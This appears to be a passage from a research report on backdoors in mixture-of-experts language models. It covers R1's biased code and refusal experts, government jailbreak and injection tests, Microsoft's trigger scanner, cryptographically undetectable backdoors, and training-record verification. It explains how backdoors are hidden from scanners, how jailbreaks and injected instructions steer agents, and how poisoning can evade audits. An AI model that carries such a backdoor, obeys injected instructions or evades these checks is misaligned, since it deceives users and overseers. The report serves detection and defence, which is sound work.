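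For comparison, CrowdStrike gives results for two unnamed Western open-weight models, one with 70 billion parameters that doesn't reason before answering and one with 120 billion that does. CrowdStrike shows how often they wrote vulnerable code when the instructions had no added detail, and reports that Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. It doesn't report how the security of their code changed when the instructions mentioned Tibet. If their code became worse too, the cause might be something many models share, such as a tendency to make mistakes when instructions contain an unusual detail.

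CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in persuading companies that AI coding tools are risky. But it published the study's design and the list of customer details it used, and anyone with enough computing power can run R1, so an independent team could repeat the experiment.

### Ten experts linked to refusals

CrowdStrike tested only R1's answers and did not examine its experts. In *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (2025), Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues at TNG Technology Consulting, a German company, looked for experts linked to R1's refusals.

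Dahlke and colleagues asked R1 756 questions about what had happened at a particular time and place, with places ranging from Heathrow to Beijing. R1 refused some, answered some at once, and reasoned before answering the rest. For each question, they counted how many times each routed expert ran while the model was reading it. An expert's score was its average count for the refused questions minus its average for the others. An expert that averaged six runs on refused questions and one on the others would score 5.

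Only a few experts stood out. Dahlke and colleagues switched off the ten with the highest scores, 0.07% of the routed experts, and asked the questions again. They also repeated the test with ten randomly chosen experts switched off instead, and switched off the original ten for 1,360 other questions about sensitive topics.

| Questions | Experts switched off | Refusals that became answers | Answers that became refusals |
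|---|---|---|---|
| 756 on times and places | Ten highest-scoring | About 40% | None |
| 756 on times and places | Ten at random | About 9% | About 1% |
| 1,360 on sensitive topics | Ten highest-scoring | 52% | 1.3% |

When Dahlke and colleagues instead forced the ten experts to run for every token, R1 refused about 10% of the questions it had previously answered immediately.

These results are good evidence that the ten experts contribute to refusals. But about half of the refusals remained without them, so other experts, attention or the shared experts must also be able to produce a refusal.

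The random control is weaker than it looks. The scoring selects experts that run often on the refused questions, whereas a random expert runs for about 3% of tokens. Switching off the ten highest-scoring experts would therefore disturb the model more than switching off ten random ones, even if none of them had anything to do with refusals. A fairer comparison would have used ten experts that run equally often on refused and answered questions.

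Refusal is also hard to separate from subject matter. The clearest group of refused questions concerned places and events in China, so some of the ten experts may handle text about China rather than refusal. Dahlke and colleagues conclude from the larger set of questions that the experts correspond to refusal in general, but that set came from a collection of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, so its subject matter is much the same. Questions that R1 refuses for other reasons, such as requests for help with a crime, would be a better test.

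Switching off the ten experts did not lower R1's scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations covering eight subjects. The score for coding rose from 7.44 to 8.56 out of 10, which suggests the test is too small to measure modest changes. Dahlke and colleagues also advise against drawing strong conclusions from the results.

*SAFEx* (2025) also starts from the idea that safety-related behaviour can depend on particular experts, and looks for experts that stand out in repeated samples of prompts.

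### Government tests of later models

DeepSeek-AI kept the same architecture for some time. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists six models that share it, including R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested R1, R1-0528 and a later model, V3.1, against four American models.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Jailbreaking means wording a request to get past a model's safety training. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their work. The DeepSeek models repeated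 four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

CAISI isn't neutral either. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary praising an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". But DeepSeek-AI's own figures also show that R1 is easy to jailbreak. In its tests without the service's filter, jailbreaking raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the filter, the share was only 4.3%.

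The summary doesn't mention backdoors or individual experts, and it reports no test like CrowdStrike's. Its findings suggest that political bias and weak safety training continued after the original R1, but they don't show whether later models also wrote worse code for particular groups. The results may not hold for DeepSeek-V4, which has a different number of experts per layer and was trained differently.

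### What could cause such a pattern

Someone may have deliberately trained R1 to write flawed code for certain groups, DeepSeek-AI may have trained it to follow Chinese censorship rules, or training may have created an association that nobody intended. More than one of these could be true.

A planted backdoor would probably work more reliably than what was seen in R1. BadMoE's triggers succeeded more than 97% of the time on most tasks, whereas R1's code for the Tibetan control system had a serious vulnerability in just over a quarter of cases. An attacker would also want flaws they could exploit, but in one of CrowdStrike's examples the code was not valid in the language R1 was supposed to use, so it might not have run. Neither point rules out a backdoor, because a careful attacker might prefer occasional, varied flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. Better evidence for a backdoor would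 be training examples that pair the names of these groups with insecure code, or one unusual weakness that appears repeatedly in code for these groups and almost never in code for anyone else.

Censorship explains the refusals more easily. CrowdStrike points out that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could undermine national unity. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also treats the result as political conformity. It would support this explanation if the labels used to train R1's safety model marked harmless answers about Tibet or Falun Gong as unsafe. It would also help to know whether models from other Chinese developers refuse the same topics. But the rules CrowdStrike cites only give a developer a reason to make a model refuse or avoid a subject, not to make it write bad code.

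Refusals that a developer trains for political reasons are deliberate and conditional, much like a backdoor. The main difference is that an attacker tries to hide a backdoor, whereas any user who asks R1 about these subjects can see it refuse.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek-AI trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have unintentionally taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative qualities, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, the effect should be modest and spread over many related names and many kinds of flaw. It should also appear for groups that most training text describes negatively for reasons unrelated to Chinese politics. CrowdStrike included one such group, the Islamic State, in its list but doesn't report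 the result.

R1's weakness to jailbreaking shows that a model can behave very differently on certain prompts even if no one deliberately trained it to. Jailbreaking prompts changed R1's behaviour far more than a mention of Tibet did. DeepSeek-AI itself reported the weakness and recommended a filter to address it.

CrowdStrike also found much the same bias, often stronger, in a smaller model, R1-distill-llama-70B. DeepSeek-AI made this model by training one of Meta's dense Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It has none of R1's experts, so either it learned the bias from those samples or the Llama model already had it. Running the same prompts on the original Llama model would show which. If the bias came from the samples, its source seems more likely to be a broad association than a narrow backdoor, because a backdoor would probably carry over only if some samples contained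 its trigger.

R1-Zero could also help to separate the explanations, because its training did not reward safe answers. If it wrote equally insecure code for these groups, the bias probably came from the base model; if it didn't, the later stages of R1's training would be the more likely source. The comparison would be imperfect because R1-Zero is generally worse at following instructions. DeepSeek-AI's paper also reports scores for three intermediate versions of R1, including one saved just before the final round of reinforcement learning. Testing that version would show whether the bias appeared before or after the safety rewards, but the paper doesn't list it as released.

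### Why finding an expert doesn't show intent

Switching off an expert can show that a behaviour depends on it, but not how the expert came to have that role. The three possible explanations, sabotage, censorship and accident, all involve training that changes how the model responds to certain subjects. That training would change the weights that process those subjects, including the weights of the experts the router selects for them. An inspector might therefore find the same experts in all three cases.

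Dahlke and colleagues used the same method on a harmless trait, whether R1 reasons in English or Chinese. They looked for experts that ran more when R1 reasoned in English. Switching off the top ten made R1 change to Chinese for 10.75% of the prompts, compared with 0.25% when they switched off ten unrelated experts. A behaviour that depends partly on a few experts is therefore not unusual in R1 and gives no reason to suspect tampering.

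Wang and colleagues could call BadMoE's altered experts part of a backdoor because they had built the backdoor themselves. If someone ran CrowdStrike's prompts with the ten refusal experts switched off and R1's code became more secure, that would connect the insecure code to those experts. It would not show whether anyone intended R1 to write insecure code.

Evidence of intent has to come from outside the weights, such as training examples made to produce the behaviour, internal messages that discuss the plan, or an employee's testimony supported by documents. Neither CrowdStrike nor Dahlke and colleagues claim to have found a deliberately malicious expert, and CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain its results.

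A company that uses R1 to write code can protect itself without knowing the cause. It can leave irrelevant details about the customer out of its prompts and check the code for security flaws before using it. CrowdStrike also recommends testing a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used, because a general benchmark is unlikely to include the details that affect its work.

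## Microsoft's backdoor scanner and the proofs that limit inspection

Someone who suspects a backdoor in a released model like R1 usually has no particular trigger to test. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models that searches for triggers without prior information about them or their effects. It found most of the backdoors in its tests, which covered only dense models. Cryptographers had proved in 2022 that an attacker can build a backdoor whose trigger no efficient search will find.

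### Signs of a backdoor

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into models and looked for differences from clean ones.

Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The researchers gave each model only the markers that chat software places before a user's message, then let it continue. It often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model family and the task.

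A trigger also changes how a model processes a prompt. When the trigger came at the start of the prompt, its tokens attended mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended very little to them. The pattern was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, because the model still had to use the user's request.

Triggers also made the output more predictable. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely to come next and close to zero when one is almost certain. A trigger that always produces the same sentence brings the entropy close to zero.

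A backdoor can often be activated without its exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. A scanner may therefore need to recover only part of a trigger, or something similar to it.

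### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, varying how the model picks each next token. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It then keeps short strings of characters that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs, and joins any that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.

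The scanner cuts the resulting strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attention}} + \delta L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}$$

averaged over the prompts. The attention term measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, with penalties for stopping at once or repeating one token. The divergence term measures how likely the model still is to give the answer it gave without the candidate. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals.

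The scanner flags a model if the total is low and at least one of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour enough. For backdoors with a fixed output, it puts the candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 means all 24 are identical. The candidate has to change this score by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it has to at least double the share of answers with known vulnerabilities.

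The scanner needs to run the model but not train it. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted its settings to the kind of backdoor they were looking for. They gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention a weight of 0.2 for fixed outputs, and swapped the two weights for insecure code. Their coding prompts came from the same test set they had used to check the backdoor. An inspector wouldn't know which settings to use and might have less suitable prompts.

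Both behaviour tests would probably miss a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, because its answers to 24 harmless questions would probably stay the same. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could add tests for more kinds of behaviour.

### Detection rates on dense models

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88%) and five of six that wrote insecure code.

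| Original model | Backdoor | Backdoored copies | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed output | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed output | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed output | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | Fixed output | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed output | 2 | 2 |
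| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

These are good results for a method that starts with no knowledge of the trigger. In the three model families where Bullwinkel and colleagues could compare their scanner with BAIT, which failed to flag BadMoE, theirs found between 67% and 100% of the backdoors and BAIT found between 43% and 92%.

But the 47 models contained only two different backdoors, each with its own trigger. For the fixed-output backdoor, the researchers poisoned half of their 2,600 training examples with the trigger. BadMoE's attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples. A model that sees a trigger less often would probably memorise it less well, leaving the scanner less leaked text to work from.

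The scanner missed five fixed-output cases. In three of them, it chose pieces of the hostile output instead of the trigger. In the other two, the strings it had extracted did not contain the trigger, though the model may have leaked it.

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but the sample is so small that the false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21% (95% upper bound). One candidate in a clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. The published result covers only the test for fixed outputs, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

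Even a low false-alarm rate would matter to a site that scans many models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise about ten false alarms for each backdoor it found. The site could check these alarms by hand, because the scanner supplies the suspected trigger.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner may miss triggers that developers add to identify copies of their models. It also needs the model files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a trigger may depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

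*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether a backdoor triggered by a topic would show up in text the model wrote without a prompt. The trigger was any message expressing an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 passages had anything to do with the backdoor, and that passage would not have activated it. The researchers tested only this kind of sampling, not Microsoft's full procedure, but a scanner that searches for repeated strings would have had almost nothing to find.

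Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the inspector already knew the harmful behaviour, which gave their methods a large advantage. The methods worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Other scanners examine the weights or the model's internal activity. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the suspect models. When Khilar trained eight more models to evade the test, the test no longer ranked the trigger first overall, though traces remained in some parts of the weights. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single internal feature detected backdoor behaviour with an AUROC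 of 0.78 to 0.87, depending on the model. Both sets of results come from dense models.

### Three backdoored MoE models

Every backdoored model in Microsoft's tests was dense, so the scanner's detection rate on MoE models is unknown. It should run on them without modification, because it uses only attention and output probabilities, which MoE models also have. But it doesn't record the router's choices, so a scan that found a backdoor would not show which experts the backdoor used.

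The best recent evidence on large MoE models comes from a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026. Contestants had to find the backdoor triggers in a dense 7-billion-parameter warm-up model and three altered copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1. According to Jane Street's results, relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three solved the first large model. No one fully identified the backdoors in the other two.

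One contestant, writing in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, compared the large models with the public DeepSeek-V3. Only attention matrices had changed, so every expert still had its original weights. The contestant then extracted the main direction of the change in each layer and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to it. In three neighbouring layers of the first model, the lists contained many tokens with a capital O or a full stop. These tokens led the contestant to the trigger, which was a starting grid for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die by simple rules. Given a grid, the model worked out the next one.

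Unlike Microsoft's scanner, this method needs the original weights. It also failed on the other two models, even though the contestant knew that each had a backdoor and which matrices had changed.

Another team, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, tried to adapt Microsoft's method to the warm-up model and found nothing useful. This wasn't a full test of the scanner, because they started from the tokens on which the altered and original models disagreed most, not from leaked text. They later searched for inputs that made the large models repeat certain words, and suggested that these inputs might be the triggers. The behaviour they proposed for the first model didn't match the one Jane Street later described, so a search can find strange behaviour without finding the backdoor.

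### A lock that only a signature can open

These failures could be due to weak methods, which researchers might improve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that better methods will not help with some backdoors. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell approvals without the bank being able to find out by testing the classifier.

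The company can do this with a digital signature. A secret key produces a signature for a message, and a public key checks whether the signature matches the message but can't produce one. It works like a lock that opens only for a note signed by the lock's owner. A locksmith could take the lock apart and learn how it checks signatures, but still couldn't forge one.

In a toy version, suppose the main details of an application are converted to the number 5, which is the message. The public key is the pair 3 and 33, and a signature is valid if its cube leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The secret key is 7. The company calculates 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 14, which is the signature.

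The applicant then asks for $20,014 instead of $20,000. The classifier reads the last two digits as a signature and cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The signature is valid, so the classifier approves the loan. If the last two digits were any other number from 0 to 32, the check would fail and the classifier would give the same decision as the original.

Anyone could break this version by trying all 33 numbers, or by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and working out the secret key. Real signatures are far longer, and one with 512 bits has about 10¹⁵⁴ possible values. Real schemes also scramble the message first, so a forger can't choose a signature and then work out a message that fits it.

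Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier. An efficient tester who can query both the original and the altered version has only a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ. The altered version will therefore do as well as the original on any accuracy test. If the bank caught some dishonest applicants, their signatures wouldn't help it forge one for a new application, because each signature fits only one message.

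The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. A computer can easily calculate these functions but can't efficiently reverse them, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. No one has proved that they exist, though few cryptographers doubt it. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester with unlimited time could try every signature.

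### When the inspector can see the weights

Having the weights doesn't help an inspector find an input that triggers this backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. Microsoft's scanner flags a model only after finding a candidate trigger that changes the model's behaviour, so it would miss this backdoor.

The inspector might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. Comparing the network with a trusted checkpoint would reveal the added or changed weights, and a careful inspector might recognise what those weights calculate.

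According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that even someone who has the weights can't elicit the hidden behaviour without the trigger. This is a weaker claim than undetectability, because an inspector might find the cryptographic circuit without being able to activate it.

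Goldwasser and colleagues separately proved that an inspector can't detect some backdoors even from the weights, but the proof covers only particular training methods. In their main example, the network has one hidden layer. The trainer fills that layer with random numbers, leaves them unchanged and trains only the output weights. A malicious trainer instead draws the numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to any input reverses the classifier's decision.

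An efficient inspector couldn't distinguish this network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and training data. The trainer could also prove that they had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because they tampered only with the random numbers. The proof that the networks can't be distinguished assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. A similar result, for a network with a different non-linear function, assumes that it is hard to find a faint pattern in random data.

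Unlike a signature, this backdoor is easy to copy, because anyone who sees an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to find the secret pattern. The researchers call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of all the weights by gradient descent, the usual method.

They also showed that an attacker can protect a signature backdoor from later training. The attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. However, a user who fine-tuned such a network would probably notice that it wasn't learning anything.

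### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers, so that a small secret change to the input no longer has much effect. This works only if the user knows roughly how large the change could be. More noise protects against larger changes but makes the answers less accurate.

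*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences with mathematical guarantees for certain kinds of task. These defences use known properties of the correct answers and only need to query the model, so they can work even if the backdoor is undetectable.

Suppose the correct answer is always the input multiplied by some fixed number, which happens to be 3, and the model gives a wrong answer only for the input 7. The user picks a random number, say 12, adds it to 7, and asks the model about 19 and 12. It answers 57 and 36, which differ by 21, the correct answer for 7. The model never receives the trigger, 7. An attacker can't prepare for this by corrupting a few particular inputs, because the user picks a new random number each time.

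The method needs a rule that connects the correct answers to different inputs, and no such rule is available for most requests to a language model. For example, a user can't work out a good summary of one document by subtracting the summaries of two others. These defences show that a backdoor can in principle be removed without first being detected, but they can't yet clean a downloaded MoE model.

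### Backdoors learned from poisoned examples

In all these cryptographic constructions, the attacker chooses the weights, the function they compute or the random numbers used in training. Most backdoors in language model research instead come from training on poisoned examples. Kaneko proved that this method can't produce a rule that only the attacker can work out.

A model trained on examples with and without the trigger learns to tell them apart. An inspector with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well. So a trigger that is too hard for the inspector to learn this way is also too hard for the backdoored model to learn.

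Kaneko tested this on four dense language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers. Under the simple rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large enough. Under the harder rule, it depended on the remainder after multiplying each number by a secret weight, adding the results and dividing the sum. Kaneko also tested three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The table shows how accurately the backdoored model and the inspector's model recognised triggers after training with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

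| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Inspector's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

With the harder rule, the backdoored models correctly recognised 82% to 87% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised the answers without learning the rule. An attacker who wanted a signature-like lock would therefore have to install it another way.

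The result helps defenders, but the proof assumes that the inspector already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing search method that was given the attacker's chosen output. This worked well when the trigger was a single string or two strings that had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

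### What applies to an expert

Microsoft's results and the impossibility proofs are compatible. The proofs show that some backdoors will escape every efficient search for a trigger, but the scanner only has to find the backdoors attackers actually use, many of which may be simple. If it finds a working trigger, anyone can confirm it by running the model, but a scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence.

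Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner finds 88% of backdoors and raises no false alarms. A model that passes would have about a 0.12% chance of having a backdoor. If half the attackers use a kind of backdoor that the scanner can't find, the chance rises to about 0.56%. The true figure depends on what attackers do, which nobody has measured.

The signature proof applies to any classifier, including one built with experts, so query-only tests can't certify that an MoE model has no backdoor. But a single expert probably couldn't check a signature alone, because it processes one token's vector and has only one non-linear stage. The small signature-checking networks that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe have a depth of four. An attacker would probably have to spread the check over several layers and use attention to combine the parts of the message, so inspecting experts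 one at a time could miss it.

The proof about inspectors who can see the weights depends on a hidden layer that stays random, so it doesn't apply to an expert trained by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts all of the expert's matrices. No one has proved that detecting a backdoor in such an expert is impossible. That doesn't make the expert safe, since BadMoE's altered experts came from ordinary training and survived several defences.

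Kaneko's result is more relevant to these experts. If an attacker could only add poisoned examples to the training data, an inspector could also learn the trigger rule from enough examples. A contributor who uploads finished weights isn't limited to learnable rules, because they could have trained the expert normally and then written a cryptographic check into the weights by hand. To know whether Kaneko's result applies, the inspector needs evidence of how the contributor made the expert.

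## Training records: proving how each expert was made

An inspector can use Kaneko's result about learnable triggers only with evidence of how an expert was made. A developer can provide that evidence by keeping a record of the training run that others can check. In 2026, researchers made such records for dense models with up to two billion parameters. No one appears to have published one for an MoE model, where small rounding differences can change which expert learns from a token.

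### Signed model files

The simplest record is a signed hash, which covers only the finished file. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight changes the hash. The publisher signs the hash, so anyone with the publisher's public key can check that their copy is the one released.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for signing models of any format or size. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user checks both the signature and the claimed signer's identity. Google (2023) points out that signing would expose attacks like PoisonGPT, because a tampered model would either fail the check or be traceable to the attacker. It also acknowledges that a signature "cannot answer every question" a user has about a model.

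A signature doesn't show how a model was trained. BadMoE's attacker uploads a backdoored model of their own, so they could sign it, and every copy would pass the signature check. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) extends signing to the records that accompany a model. This would stop anyone from changing a developer's statement about the training data undetected, but the original statement could still be false.

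The developer of an MoE model could also sign a separate hash for each expert. At 32 bytes per hash, the list for Kimi K3's 82,432 routed experts would take up about 2.6 megabytes. Someone with a modified copy could then find the changed experts without downloading the original weights.

### Recomputing selected steps

Training consists of many small steps, each of which runs the model on a batch of examples and adjusts its weights based on the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers save the weights at intervals and record which examples they used and in what order. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

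The results may not match exactly, because different machines round numbers differently. The verifier therefore allows a small difference. In the definition given by *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a record is valid if every interval satisfies

$$d\left(\theta_{i+1},\; g(\theta_i, x_i)\right) \le \epsilon$$

where $\theta_i$ is one set of saved weights, $x_i$ is the data used next, and $g$ is the training procedure. The function $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

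Jia and colleagues designed the method to settle who owns a stolen model and to check training done on other people's computers. A thief has the final weights but not the training history. Jia and colleagues argue that reconstructing a history by running the training backwards takes at least as much computation as training the model. That difficulty offers little protection against a developer who hides a backdoor, because the developer did train the model and only has to misdescribe a few batches.

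The tolerance also makes forgery easier. Suppose it is 0.01, and a stolen model's weights are a distance of 10 from a random starting point. The thief can save 1,100 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two as checkpoints, and claim a learning rate so low that each step barely moves the weights. Neighbouring points are about 0.009 apart, so every interval passes even though no training took place. A verifier might reject such a low learning rate, but a better forgery could use more believable settings. Published attacks on the method include those in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

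A dishonest developer can use the tolerance too. If a few poisoned documents change the weights by less than $\epsilon$, the developer can leave them out of the record and still pass. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism, citing the finding by Souly and colleagues that a few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

### Testing whether the developer used the declared data

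Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to verify which data had produced a model. In their approach, the developer commits to a random seed before training, and so can't search for a more convenient one afterwards. The seed is the number a computer uses to generate the run's "random" numbers, such as the starting weights.

This also helps against one of the undetectable backdoors devised by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers. If a public procedure generates those numbers from the committed seed, the verifier can regenerate them and check whether the trainer replaced any.

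Choi and colleagues also use temporary overfitting, a model's tendency to predict text unusually well soon after training on it. A verifier can test a checkpoint on the documents the developer claims to have used just before saving it. If the model predicts them no better than similar documents it hasn't seen, the claim is probably false. Choi and colleagues report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on Proof-of-Learning.

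The test is worse at detecting secretly added data. Suppose a developer declares 1,000 documents but trains on those and 250 others. The declared documents will all show signs of having been used in training, and the verifier has no copies of the other 250 to test. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that this approach, which they compared with their own, could not reliably detect added data.

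### Making every step repeatable

A verifier wouldn't need the tolerance if training gave identical results on every machine. It normally doesn't, because computers round after each operation, so the order of a sum matters. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into many parts and combine them in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even one chip can give different results if it schedules the work differently.

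*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs these operations in the same order on all supported hardware. Verde itself settles disputes between trainers who report different results for the same job. The trainers save and hash their checkpoints, then repeat a small part of the training so that a referee can tell who is right. This protects the customer as long as at least one trainer is honest.

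Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn used RepOps to train Open-1B, a dense model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different kind of chip, and should get exactly the published result.

At the speed Donaghy and colleagues report for their hardware, repeating a typical training step would take about 15 minutes on one of their chips, and repeating all 80,957 steps would take about 2.4 years. They want many volunteers to check a few steps each. Some steps would take longer to check because an auditor who has only the saved checkpoints may have to repeat up to 100 steps, which would take about a day.

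Training with RepOps took about five times as long as with standard software. Partly for this reason, Open-1B was trained on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI. Open-1B's average score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

### A signed log with random checks

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, needs much less computation because it repeats only a sample of the training steps. During training, a program logs a signed entry for each step, containing hashes of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. The program also repeats a random selection of steps, 1% in the main tests, to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result.

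The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a dense model with 2.02 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma measured these increases over only 100 million tokens of training, so they didn't fully train a model of that size.

The chance of detecting a dishonest developer depends on how many steps the developer falsifies. If the developer spreads 250 poisoned documents across 250 steps and the program checks 1% of all steps, the chance that it checks at least one poisoned step is about 92% (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If the developer puts all the documents into ten steps, that chance falls to just under 10%. A single step of Open-1B's training processed at least 768 passages of text, so 250 short documents could fit into one step.

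Liu and Sharma report that their method is almost certain to detect any meaningful amount of poisoning, but they spread their test attacks evenly over the training run. An attack concentrated in a few steps would be harder to catch, though it is unclear whether a backdoor learned that quickly would survive the rest of training.

The checking program also runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer can't copy its secrets or alter its behaviour. Their protocol could use a stronger cryptographic guarantee instead, but they chose the disguised program because it is faster.

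### Zero-knowledge proofs

Many developers won't publish their data, and some won't publish their weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, Garg, Goel and colleagues defined what such a proof should guarantee for training and noted that general-purpose methods would be impractically slow. *zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. According to Liu and Sharma, the method took less than a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million parameters.

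These proofs take a lot of computation because they must cover every intermediate value in the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of their overhead, describes VeriLoRA, which proves individual steps of LoRA fine-tuning for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps one after another would take 34 to 69 hours. That may be acceptable for a short fine-tuning run, but VeriLoRA doesn't prove how the developer trained the original model, whose weights stay fixed during fine-tuning.

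*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also ties its proofs to an approved dataset. If a developer uses an unapproved example, skips an update or changes the order of the updates, the proof should fail.

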